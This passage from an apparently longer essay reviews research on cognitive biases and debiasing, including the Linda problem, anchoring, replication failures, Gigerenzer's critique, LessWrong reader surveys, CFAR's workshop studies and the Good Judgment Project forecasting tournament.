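The commenter who wrote the longest reply agreed that people should think in large models but denied that this counted against Bayes. For Jaynes, a probability always belongs to some model, and what a speaker means by a vague word can be one more unknown in that model. The commenter argued that Ngo's alternative, degrees of truth, explains nothing about how people work out what a word means in context, but granted that Bayesianism by itself offers little or no help in solving these problems. So both Ngo and the commenter thought that the difficult part of reasoning comes before Bayes' rule can be applied.

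*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* (2025) disputes the claim that Einstein could not have been right unless his reasoning had a Bayesian component. A reader who identified as a Bayesian replied that Yudkowsky seemed less dogmatic than before, and that he himself had learned more about the limits of Bayes from LessWrong and MIRI than from frequentists. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *EAs should use less Bayesian reasoning*, listed faults such as poor calibration and a tendency to anchor on other people's figures. One commenter objected that several of these are complaints about doing Bayesian reasoning badly, which any Bayesian would share. The commenter thought a better argument for using less Bayesian reasoning was that nobody is entitled to a precise prior when evidence is sparse and several models compete.

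## Research on cognitive bias and attempts to correct for it

Yudkowsky took his account of correct reasoning from probability theory and his account of how people fall short of it from psychology. In the early 1970s, the Israeli psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to argue that people judge probabilities using heuristics, mental shortcuts that are usually good enough but also produce cognitive biases.

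### Three experiments

The best-known experiment is about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, put this to 142 undergraduates, and 85% chose the second answer. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In symbols,

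$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\,P(B\mid A)\le P(A)$$

Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students had judged how well each answer fitted Linda. Adding feminism to an answer makes it fit her better but lowers its probability.

Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to eliminate the error. Students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so a new group rated the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, where that reading makes less sense. Still, 82% rated "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller". The error rate fell to 57% when the second statement included "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and to 56% when students were asked which statement they would bet on. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made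 the error in the rating version.

Professional forecasters made the same error about world events. In 1982, one group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%. The extra detail more than tripled the estimate, though it could only make the event less likely.

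The second experiment, from 1974, used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or at 65. People watched it stop, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then guessed the percentage. The median guess was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't shrink the gap. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that this effect, called anchoring, occurs because people start from the number in front of them and stop adjusting too soon, once they reach an answer that sounds plausible.

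The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes two studies of it by Roger Buehler and colleagues. In the first, psychology students near the end of a year-long thesis predicted when they would hand it in, both realistically and if everything went as badly as it could. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than their realistic prediction and 7 more than their worst case. In the second, students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

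### Learn the bias, notice it, correct for it

LessWrong turned this literature into a procedure in which readers learned about a bias, watched for it in their own thinking, and adjusted for it. The Sequences paired many of the experiments with a remedy. Against the conjunction fallacy, Yudkowsky told readers to feel each added detail as a burden and to require separate support for it. Against anchoring, he advised discarding a suspicious first number and making a fresh estimate, or dwelling for a while on a number at the other extreme. For the planning fallacy, the remedy was the "outside view," which meant ignoring the details of a plan and asking how long similar projects had taken.

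The outside view requires no self-observation, since people can apply it to every project whether or not they feel optimistic. To use the remedy for anchoring, they have to notice that they have been anchored, but anchored people usually deny it and can't tell how far the number has moved them. The verbal version of Bayes' rule has the same gap, since it gives the direction of a correction but not its size.

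The outside view helps only if people use it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman described a team he led in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. The team expected it to take about two years. When Kahneman asked about comparable teams, a curriculum expert in the group recalled that around 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The team carried on as planned, and the book took eight years. Kahneman wrote that decades of studying these errors had done little to improve his own intuitions.

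### Biases about the end of the world

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, applied the method to human extinction. A draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky 2006) predates his first essays on Overcoming Bias.

The chapter describes how each of the known biases would affect someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe. People judge how likely a disaster is by how easily they remember one, and nobody remembers an extinction. Residents of flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they have lived through as the worst one possible. People's concern also hardly grows with the number of victims. In one survey, respondents would pay $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People also wait for others to react. When smoke came under the door of a waiting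 room, 75% of those sitting alone reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to notice.

People tend to be overconfident in their estimates, and expertise helps less than one would hope. When researchers asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer to a factual question, the true answer fell outside the range 42.6% of the time. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. They gave ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

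Under the conjunction rule, adding details to a story cannot make it more probable. Yet a detailed story about a disaster seems more likely than it is, and so does a detailed reassurance that depends on five things all going well. People also overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all occur, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. Yudkowsky noted that extinction could happen in many separate ways, so people can be expected to underestimate its probability. Critics later used the conjunction rule to argue against scenarios of AI catastrophe.

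Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks" is a good survey, but the experiments in it are about birds, theses and African countries, and he admitted that there was no experimental literature on how people think about extinction. Near the end he lists reasons why so few people work on such risks, all of which are reasons someone would worry too little. The same research could explain why someone worries too much, since films make some disasters easy to picture and vivid scenarios feel probable. A list of biases doesn't show which of them is strongest in a given case.

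Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He told readers to refute an opponent's factual errors before mentioning psychology, and warned that every true but uncomfortable idea will resemble some known bias. He also used himself as an example. He had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018, and later called that statement "complete gibberish".

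### How knowing about biases can hurt

In April 2007 Yudkowsky described telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He then remembered whom he was talking to and added that she must apply this to herself as well. She replied that it was great and that she would use it all the time. An acquaintance of his learned that experts are overconfident, decided that nobody should trust their forecasts, and then made an elaborate forecast of his own. *[SEQ RERUN] Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, a thread from the forum's communal rereading of the Sequences, summarised the lesson that knowing about biases won't bring people closer to the truth if they use that knowledge only against beliefs they dislike.

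Yudkowsky's evidence came from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), by the political scientists Taber and Lodge. They gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, spent more effort attacking the other side's, and sought out sources that agreed with them. Their attitudes became more extreme after they read a balanced set of arguments. The students who knew the most about politics showed these biases most strongly, presumably because they could come up with more counterarguments. If knowledge about biases has the same effect, a course in rationality could make people harder to persuade.

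Later research supports a milder version of this. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found that people on both sides generally moved towards the evidence they read. Dan Kahan and colleagues had reported that Americans who were good with numbers were especially likely to misread data on gun control in their own side's favor. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four later studies that did not find such effects, and a fifth, from 2023, that addressed criticisms of the earlier replications and didn't find them either. However, Stanovich et al. (2013) reviewed research on "myside bias", the habit of evaluating evidence in a way that favors one's own opinions, and found that it has very little relation to intelligence. So intelligence probably doesn't make people more one-sided,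 but it doesn't protect them much either.

### The bias blind spot

The second step of the procedure, noticing the bias in oneself, is also difficult, because people tend to think they are less biased than others. In surveys that Pronin, Lin and Ross reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), people rated themselves as less subject to various biases than the average American, their classmates and other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that the rating was accurate after reading how a bias could have produced it.

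Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested whether more intelligent people have a smaller bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others. They described seven biases, most of them from the Kahneman and Tversky tradition, to 482 students. The students rated how likely they themselves were to commit each one and how likely the average student at their university was, and the difference between the two ratings measured their blind spot. The researchers compared it with SAT scores, a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and two questionnaires about thinking habits. The correlations were all positive, from about 0.10 to 0.26, so students who scored higher on these measures tended to have larger blind spots.

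Jonah Lehrer reported the study in *The New Yorker* as showing that smart people are more prone to bias. In the LessWrong thread *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* from that year, the member VincentYu checked the paper and showed that it does not support that claim. Most biases get weaker or stay the same as cognitive ability rises, and the study concerned only people's opinion of their own biases.

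Other members pointed out that a bright student who claims to be less biased than average may simply be correct. To guard against this, the researchers had chosen biases on which intelligence had given no advantage in earlier work, and they reported little advantage in their own sample. But one member found that students with higher SAT scores did better on three of the nine questions. The evidence that intelligence enlarges the blind spot is therefore weak, though there is fairly good evidence that it doesn't remove the blind spot. The discussion was careful, but one participant objected to its premise that LessWrong was there to correct the journalist, and complained of a "collective intellectual arrogance" on the site.

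People can also notice a bias and not want to correct it. In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo found that when a belief has moral weight, such as faith in a friend, people often know that they hold it more strongly than the evidence supports and think that they should.

### Which findings survived

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky urged startled readers to consult the original studies, and assured them that researchers had already tried the obvious ways to eliminate the effects and found that they persisted. A few years later, psychologists began repeating famous experiments on a large scale, and many of the results did not replicate. In 2015, a collaboration of 270 researchers repeated 100 published studies. Nearly all the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

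Social priming, the idea that a passing cue can change behavior without a person's knowledge, did worst. In the most famous study, students who had unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with infrared timers and found no slowing, except when the people running the sessions expected it. Yudkowsky had written about priming in the Sequences. Scott Alexander went further in "Never Leave Your Room", a 2009 LessWrong post about experiments in which, for example, the sight of a briefcase made people play an economic game more competitively.

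Erik Mac Giolla and colleagues (2024) collected 70 close replications of social priming studies. Eighteen had at least one of the original researchers on the team, and 12 of those found a significant effect. None of the 52 independent replications did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. People on LessWrong had believed the original studies, as had Kahneman, who told readers of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that "disbelief is not an option". He later conceded that he had put too much faith in small studies.

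Anchoring replicated much better. In the first Many Labs project (2014), 6,344 people in 36 groups took part in repeats of 13 experiments. Ten effects clearly replicated, including anchoring, which was larger than in the original study on all four questions used. One effect was weak, and the two that failed to replicate were both from priming studies, in which people saw an American flag or a picture of money.

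But the 2008 chapter went beyond classic anchoring, claiming that almost any information can contaminate a judgement and suggesting that watching *The Terminator* might anchor people's views of AI. In the classic experiment, people have to compare a number with the quantity they are estimating. David Shanks and colleagues (2020) tested whether numbers that merely happen to be nearby change what people think a product costs, and found little or no effect. The chapter also cited a supermarket study in which a sign limiting customers to 12 cans of soup led them to buy more. Cornell University found in 2018 that the study's lead researcher, Brian Wansink, had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers, mostly on eating habits. The soup result may be true, but this record is a reason to trust it less than the chapter did.

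### Gigerenzer's objection

An experiment can replicate without showing that people made an error. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued since the early 1990s that many supposed biases are sensible behavior that researchers have judged by the wrong standard. People in conversation assume that a speaker says things for a reason, so someone who is told about Linda's politics in the Linda problem will reasonably suppose that they matter to the question, and may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Gigerenzer also relied on the frequentist view that a single event has no probability, in which case an answer about one woman can't violate the laws of probability.

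Gigerenzer pointed out that the errors shrink when people think in counts rather than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman had already found this with a question about a health survey. When they asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made that error. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) used counts on problems like the mammogram puzzle and raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 46%. A 2017 meta-analysis of such experiments found a smaller improvement, from about 4% to 24%. Yudkowsky's explanation of the mammogram puzzle also uses counts, in a group of 10,000 women.

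Tversky and Kahneman's best reply is an experiment that doesn't mention probability. A die has four green faces and two red ones. The player picks a sequence and wins $25 if it turns up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can never appear without the shorter one, so it is a worse bet, but 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. The longer sequence looks more like the rolls of a mostly green die. Doctors made a similar mistake with symptoms. On average, 91% ranked a likely symptom together with an unlikely one as more probable than the unlikely one alone. Afterwards, 60 of 62 confirmed that they had not read the single symptom as the patient's only one.

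Misunderstanding can't explain these results, but how often people make the error in the Linda problem depends a good deal on the setting. Charness, Karni and Levin repeated the experiment in 2010 with and without small payments for a correct answer, and let some participants discuss it first. About 58% of people working alone and unpaid got it wrong, compared with a third of those working alone for pay and about a tenth of paid groups of three. These rates are all well below the original 85%, and they suggest that talking to other people may be a better remedy than watching one's own thoughts.

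Gigerenzer claims more broadly that simple rules can beat elaborate calculation when the future is uncertain, because an elaborate method also fits chance patterns in past data. One of his favorite examples is dividing savings equally among the available funds. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues (2009) compared this rule with 14 more sophisticated investment models on seven datasets, and none was consistently better.

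Researchers studying bias have sometimes made statistical errors themselves. In 1985 Tversky and two co-authors concluded that basketball fans who believe in a "hot hand" are seeing patterns in chance, since players were no more likely to score after a run of hits. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018) found a mistake in that comparison. When a fair coin is tossed three times, the fraction of tosses following a head that are also heads averages 5/12, or about 42%, not 50%, over all the sequences in which some toss follows a head. A player who scores equally often after hits and misses in a short record is therefore doing better after hits than chance would predict. After correction for this, the original data show some evidence of a hot hand.

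Tversky and Kahneman wrote that they studied errors to find out how normal judgement works, as others study optical illusions. They never thought heuristics were generally bad. Gigerenzer's criticism is strongest where an experimenter has to decide what a question means. It is much weaker against the planning fallacy, because the students gave their own completion dates and then missed them.

### Trials of debiasing training

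Early attempts to correct for bias had discouraging results. In an experiment described in Yudkowsky's chapter, people judged whether a city had been negligent in not guarding against a flood. Of those who didn't know that a flood had happened, 24% thought precautions had been necessary. Of those who knew, 57% called the city negligent, and telling people to avoid hindsight bias lowered this only to 56%. Calibration training helped more. After getting feedback on one set of questions and a long explanation of overconfidence, people missed the true answer 19% of the time, down from 34%, though they were aiming for 2%.

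Specific instructions seem to reduce bias more than general warnings do. In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues found that people judged evidence about the death penalty more evenly when asked whether they would have accepted the same study if it had come out the other way. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't have this effect.

The most encouraging trials came from a program for US intelligence analysts. Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) had people either play a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback on three biases, or watch a video that explained the same biases. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months later. The video reduced it by about 19% both times. *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), by members of the same group, reported that people who thought themselves unusually free of bias learned less from such training.

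These tests used questions much like those in the training, and it is harder to show that people reason better when nobody has reminded them about bias. Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues (2019) trained 290 graduate students with one of the games, either before or after the students worked on a business case that they had no reason to connect with the training. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the disastrous option. The students' timetables determined who trained first, so the result is a little less secure than one from a randomized trial.

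Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) analysed four years of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in which some participants were randomly assigned to receive less than an hour of training in base rates, averaging and common biases. The trained participants' forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than those of the untrained. That is a useful improvement from such brief training, though the training had prepared them for exactly this task.

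Training can also change the first answers that come to mind. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2021) briefly explained the bat-and-ball problem to participants. In this problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After the training, most participants solved problems of this kind correctly, even under time pressure and while holding something else in memory, and the improvement lasted at least two months.

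This research does not establish that studying a long list of biases helps a person run a company, choose a career or judge a theory about AI more wisely. J. E. Korteling and colleagues (2021) searched for studies that had tested people at least two weeks after training or on a different kind of task, and found 12. Eleven tested whether the effects lasted. They often did, and games again worked better than videos. Only one study tested whether people carried the skill over to a different setting.

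## Tests of whether the training worked

Academic trials found that training can reduce particular biases, sometimes for months. LessWrong's members hoped for much more, and thought that people who had learned instrumental rationality should be doing visibly better in life. Yudkowsky liked to say that rationalists should win. Within weeks of the forum's opening, members were asking whether rationalists were actually more successful.

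### Alexander's doubts

Scott Alexander wrote in April 2009 that he saw little sign that the training worked. He doubted the value of "extreme rationality", his name for whatever Overcoming Bias and LessWrong taught beyond the good sense of an intelligent person with some knowledge of science, which he didn't dispute was valuable. He said extreme rationality had given him a great deal of clarity of mind, but he could think of almost no practical benefits, such as money, status, popularity or scientific discovery.

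Another member had recently asked readers to list what they had gained, and only a handful replied. Anna Salamon, who later co-founded CFAR, gave one of the few impressive lists. She was surprised there weren't more, because coincidence and the placebo effect alone should have produced some success stories. Alexander also looked at a precedent, General Semantics, a movement Alfred Korzybski had founded in the 1930s to train people to think clearly. Its followers had not included an unusual number of geniuses.

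Alexander offered several explanations. Many people lack the willpower to carry out good decisions, so more rationality won't help them until they have more willpower. People who are foolish about politics or religion are often careful about business, where mistakes cost them money. Much skill is unconscious, so a pool player doesn't get better by studying the equations that govern the balls. Success also depends on height, social skills, luck and many other things. He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was about 0.1. If so, differences in rationality would account for only 1% of the variation in success (0.1 squared).

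He proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a week or so and note each one where LessWrong's techniques had a serious chance of changing the result. He had tried this himself for a few days and found practically no such decisions.

One commenter replied that intelligent people make predictable mistakes all the time, such as trying to persuade others by explaining what they themselves would gain. Another answered that anyone could learn this from a single post, in a tiny fraction of the time it takes to read the whole site. Other commenters questioned what should count as winning. If the lottery were the only way to get rich, they argued, every rich person would be a foolish gambler, even though sensible people would be better off on average. Someone else thought the main benefit was avoiding disasters such as joining a cult.

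These replies are reasonable, but they describe benefits that are hard to see. A small average gain, or a disaster that never happened, shows up only in comparisons of large groups of people. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later asked the Singularity Institute for achievements that outsiders could recognise. The reader surveys provide very little evidence about worldly success. In 2012 the median income among the 644 respondents who reported one was $35,000, but about 41% of all respondents were students.

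### Friedman's charge

In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Salamon asked why most people settle into one way of studying or writing without testing whether others work better. Patri Friedman, a libertarian activist known for promoting settlements at sea, was disappointed that the commenters seemed to enjoy analysing the problem more than solving it. That September he argued in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* that LessWrong was probably harmful to people who wanted to become more effective.

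Friedman thought the hard part of instrumental rationality was making oneself work on important tasks. A blog keeps offering short, entertaining posts, which people tend to read when they are avoiding those tasks. He considered LessWrong worse than ordinary entertainment because readers counted the time as self-improvement. He made an exception for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter serial, because its readers knew they were relaxing.

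People usually get good at something through what psychologists call deliberate practice: effortful, often unpleasant exercises aimed at a specific skill. Friedman wanted LessWrong to become more like a martial arts school, with local groups, exercises and paid teachers. Everyone who had told him they got useful practice from the community had got it at meetups.

Some readers protested that they read the site for fun, or to learn about biases and threats to humanity. Friedman added a note accepting that this was harmless. Salamon replied in *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help*. She agreed that reading a blog is a poor way to learn a skill like cooking or selling, which people can learn by trial and error. But she also described a man she called Jim, who was looking for a career that would improve humanity's future. He couldn't choose one by trial and error because he might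 never find out whether he had chosen well, so she thought he needed the kind of careful reasoning LessWrong taught.

Friedman judged how people used the site from his own experience and what some friends told him. The median respondent to the 2012 survey spent ten minutes a day on LessWrong, which is too little to ruin anyone's productivity. His complaint about practice is stronger. In her reply, Salamon explains why Jim needed good judgement, but not how reading would give it to him or how he could tell that it had.

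### Calibration in the reader surveys

Members could at least measure their calibration. In 2012 the survey's organisers asked readers to guess when Thomas Bayes was born and to give the probability that their guess was within 20 years of the right answer, 1701. Readers gave an average probability of 34%, and about 16% of them were right. Of the 118 who were about 50% sure, only 17% were right, and of the 33 who were about 80% sure, 36% were. Alexander called the results "atrocious". He found that members with at least two years on the site and at least 100 karma did no better.

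A commenter on the *2012 survey results* pointed out that a single question can't settle the matter, however many people answer it. If a question is harder than it looks, nearly everyone will appear overconfident. This question was probably harder than it looked. Alexander noted that Bayesian statistics seems modern, and the median guess was 1780.

The organisers asked ten questions in 2014, and the answers to individual questions still looked terrible. When readers had to name the best-selling video game, for example, only 13% of those who were 50% sure of their answer were right, and only 44% of those who were 100% sure were right. The organisers concluded that most readers were neglecting the basics of rationality.

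Dan Keys, a research associate at CFAR, thought that judging the questions one at a time repeated the mistake of 2012. If a thousand people answer a question about a racehorse, those who know little about racing will mostly guess Secretariat, the one name they remember, and give it perhaps a 30% chance of being right. If Secretariat is the answer, they will all look badly underconfident, though they only made the same lucky guess. These errors average out only over many questions.

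Keys therefore pooled all ten questions. Of the 1,503 respondents in the *2014 Survey Results*, 1,141 had given usable answers to all of them. They expected to get 47.9% of the questions right and got 44.0%, so they were overconfident by about four percentage points. The gap was about 1.5 points among members with at least 1,000 karma and among the 91 who had attended a CFAR workshop. But people with very high test scores had the same small gap, and the overall correlation between involvement and overconfidence was weak, at −0.085. The committed members may have been better calibrated before they joined.

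Another commenter objected that large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Keys had also checked the whole range of answers, and found that when readers' stated probability went up by ten points, their chance of being right went up by about nine. Ten trivia questions are not many, but they are much better evidence than one, and they suggest that readers were slightly overconfident. Keys had the impression that people in published studies do worse, though he had no directly comparable figures.

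### The 2012 bias questions

CFAR also put five questions from the research on cognitive bias into the 2012 survey. In one, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Respondents had to say whether a married person was looking at an unmarried person. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Most people answer that there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Anne is married. In the survey 46% got it right, compared with about 14% in a sample of Canadian university students.

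Another question concerned two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Readers had to choose which would have more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were girls. The answer is the smaller hospital, because percentages vary more in small groups. Readers also chose between $55 today and $75 in 60 days, and taking the $55 suggests extreme impatience.

To test for anchoring, the organisers had readers generate a random number before guessing the height of the world's tallest redwood. American respondents as a whole showed an anchoring effect of 0.14, meaning that a random number 100 feet higher raised their average guess by 14 feet. In the last question, readers chose one of three migraine drugs for a poor patient. One drug was plainly inferior to another, and including it tends to make the better of those two look more attractive.

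Keys ranked respondents by the strength of their ties to LessWrong, based on how they used the site, how much of the Sequences they had read, their karma, their time in the community and whether they had been to a meetup. The table compares the third of respondents with the weakest ties to the third with the strongest.

| | Published sample | Weakest ties | Strongest ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the Jack, Anne and George puzzle | 14% | 31% | 58% |
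| Chose the smaller hospital | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose to wait for $75 | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Chose the drug that the decoy doesn't favor | no figure | 44% | 57% |
| Size of the anchoring effect | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

*The anchoring figures for LessWrong are for American respondents. In similar published studies that made the randomness obvious, the effect was about 0.3.*

LessWrong readers did better than the published samples wherever Keys could compare them. On three questions, readers with stronger ties to LessWrong also did better than those with weaker ties. Intelligence accounts for little of this, since adjusting for test scores only shrank the gap on the puzzle from 27 points to 24. Someone suggested that committed members had simply put more effort into the survey, but another member found that people who solved the puzzle had not skipped significantly fewer questions.

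Familiarity with the questions is a more serious problem. The hospital question is a classic from Tversky and Kahneman, and one reader recognised the type from *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A commenter thought a post on the forum had already discussed the puzzle. The drug question may have measured a habit of thinking like an economist, since readers could work out that the more expensive drug cost $12.50 for each extra three-hour migraine it prevented. People with strong ties did no better than people with weak ones on anchoring, which the Sequences covered at length.

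Keys listed all the obvious explanations himself: LessWrong might make people more rational, teach them to recognise standard test questions, or attract people who were already good at them. One survey can't separate these explanations. A member who had met many others in person thought some were impressively rational in everyday life, but about as many were terribly irrational and would probably still do well on such a test.

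### CFAR's trial and its 2015 study

CFAR opened in 2012 with much of what Friedman had asked for, including paid instructors and group exercises done in person. Its staff tried to measure the results from the start. That summer they ran a small randomised trial, admitting some applicants to a workshop by chance and turning others away. Both the admitted and the rejected applicants, along with their friends, filled in surveys beforehand and about a year later. The staff also interviewed people about intellectual topics to score their reasoning, but the scores were too unreliable to use.

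CFAR had still not published the trial when it released its next study three years later. A member of the control group complained that this made him trust the new data less. Keys replied that the trial had been too small to tell them much, but called not writing it up "a mistake" and promised to post the results. The later report mentions two of them, significant gains in emotional stability and in self-efficacy (people's belief that they can handle problems). Keys cautioned that a small trial with many outcomes easily produces false positives and exaggerates the effects it finds. The two gains are weak evidence without the full list of outcomes.

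Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared what people said about themselves shortly before a four-day workshop with what they said about a year after it. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey between February 2014 and April 2015, 135 completed the second. The study had no control group because, to create one, CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and keep them away for a year.

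Keys reported each change as an effect size, written d:

$$d=\frac{\text{average after}-\text{average before}}{\text{standard deviation before}}$$

The effect size d expresses a change in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores are spread, so it allows comparisons between questionnaires with different scales. An effect of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. The gain in conscientiousness was 0.24. The heights of American men have a standard deviation of about three inches, so an equivalent gain in height would be about three quarters of an inch.

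| | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | 0.36 | yes |
| Finding new techniques that work | 0.34 | yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | yes |
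| Self-efficacy | 0.16 | yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | yes |
| Jack, Anne and George puzzle | 0.19 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | no |

13 of the 24 measures in the report improved significantly. If nothing had changed, one or two might have done so by chance. Participants said they found a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 before. They tried more techniques, and more of those worked, though they hadn't heard of more. They were also happier with their love lives, mainly because the share who had a partner rose from 58% to 67%.

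The report gives almost no evidence about whether participants became less biased. Keys included tests of calibration, anchoring and framing (how the wording of a choice affects people's answers), but participants showed no significant bias on any of them before the workshop, so there was nothing for the workshop to reduce. On the Jack, Anne and George puzzle, 34% answered correctly before the workshop and 43% after. Different people answered it each time so that nobody could remember the solution, and with such small groups the nine-point difference could easily be chance.

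Almost all the other data were self-reported. Participants who had paid about $4,000 for a workshop might want to believe it had worked. Keys noted that they also had a reason to look good on the first survey, since they were about to meet the people who would read it. He was more concerned about questions where the workshop had taught people which answer was desirable. CFAR told participants to plan for obstacles and make use of their emotions, and afterwards they reported doing both. Those answers contributed to the study's two largest effects, which are therefore the least trustworthy.

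Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, is a problem if the people who got nothing out of the workshop were less likely to reply. If the 61 who dropped out hadn't changed at all, every effect would shrink by 31%, and the gain in conscientiousness would fall from 0.24 to about 0.17. Keys thought this assumption was too pessimistic. The first tenth to reply reported the largest improvements, but among the rest, those who needed reminders reported nearly as much improvement as those who replied earlier. He also kept contacting the missing participants from the last two workshops until 88% had answered, and the average improvement in those workshops was the same as in the whole sample. Keys checked this carefully, and attrition probably didn't create the results.

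People might also have improved without a workshop. But Keys pointed out that most of these traits don't rise on average during people's twenties, and that conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year. The two surveys were six to eighteen months apart, and people with longer gaps between them hadn't improved more.

The last problem is regression to the mean. Someone who signs up for a course when life is going unusually badly will probably feel better a year later whatever the course was like. Keys noted that many participants had signed up months in advance, which gave them time to recover before the first survey. He also asked CFAR's staff to rate whether people tended to arrive at a low point (−10) or a high point (10). The five who replied gave an average of 0.4, and all stressed that they were guessing. Their replies are weak evidence on what may be the most important question about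 the study, which would have been settled by a control group.

One commenter suggested comparing participants with applicants who couldn't come because of a scheduling conflict. Keys answered that there were too few. CFAR had considered surveying LessWrong readers or newsletter subscribers instead, but decided against it for this study. The study gives good reason to think that participants who replied felt better about their lives and habits a year later, and some reason to credit the workshop, but no reason to think they judged facts more accurately.

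### The Good Judgment Project

While CFAR was developing its workshops, a group of psychologists was testing training on a much larger scale. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency paid for a tournament in forecasting world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to compete. In September 2011, for instance, forecasters had to give the probability that six-nation talks on North Korea's nuclear programme would resume before the end of the year.

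The organisers scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The talks did not resume, so a forecaster who said 10% scored 0.01 and one who said 70% scored 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters can't improve their score by describing themselves generously, and they do best on average by reporting what they believe.

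This was the tournament in which Chang and colleagues found that a short training course modestly improved accuracy. Forecasters were also randomly assigned to work in teams or alone. Moore, Swift and colleagues studied the forecasters' confidence over three years and found that they were overconfident by about three percentage points, or about one point if they had both training and a team. The four-point gap among LessWrong readers in 2014 is close to the three-point figure, though answering trivia questions from memory is a different task from following the news and revising a forecast.

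The project also tested whether its best forecasters had just been lucky. Each year it picked out the top 2%, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. If they had only been lucky, most would have regressed toward the mean the following year, but about 70% stayed in the top group. Luck can't explain most of their success, though being placed in teams with one another also helped them.

These results support several of LessWrong's recommendations, such as putting numbers on beliefs, starting from base rates and scoring one's predictions. They also support Friedman's view that people learn by practising. The forecasters made hundreds of predictions and found out how accurate they were, which is practice that people don't get from reading an essay on overconfidence.

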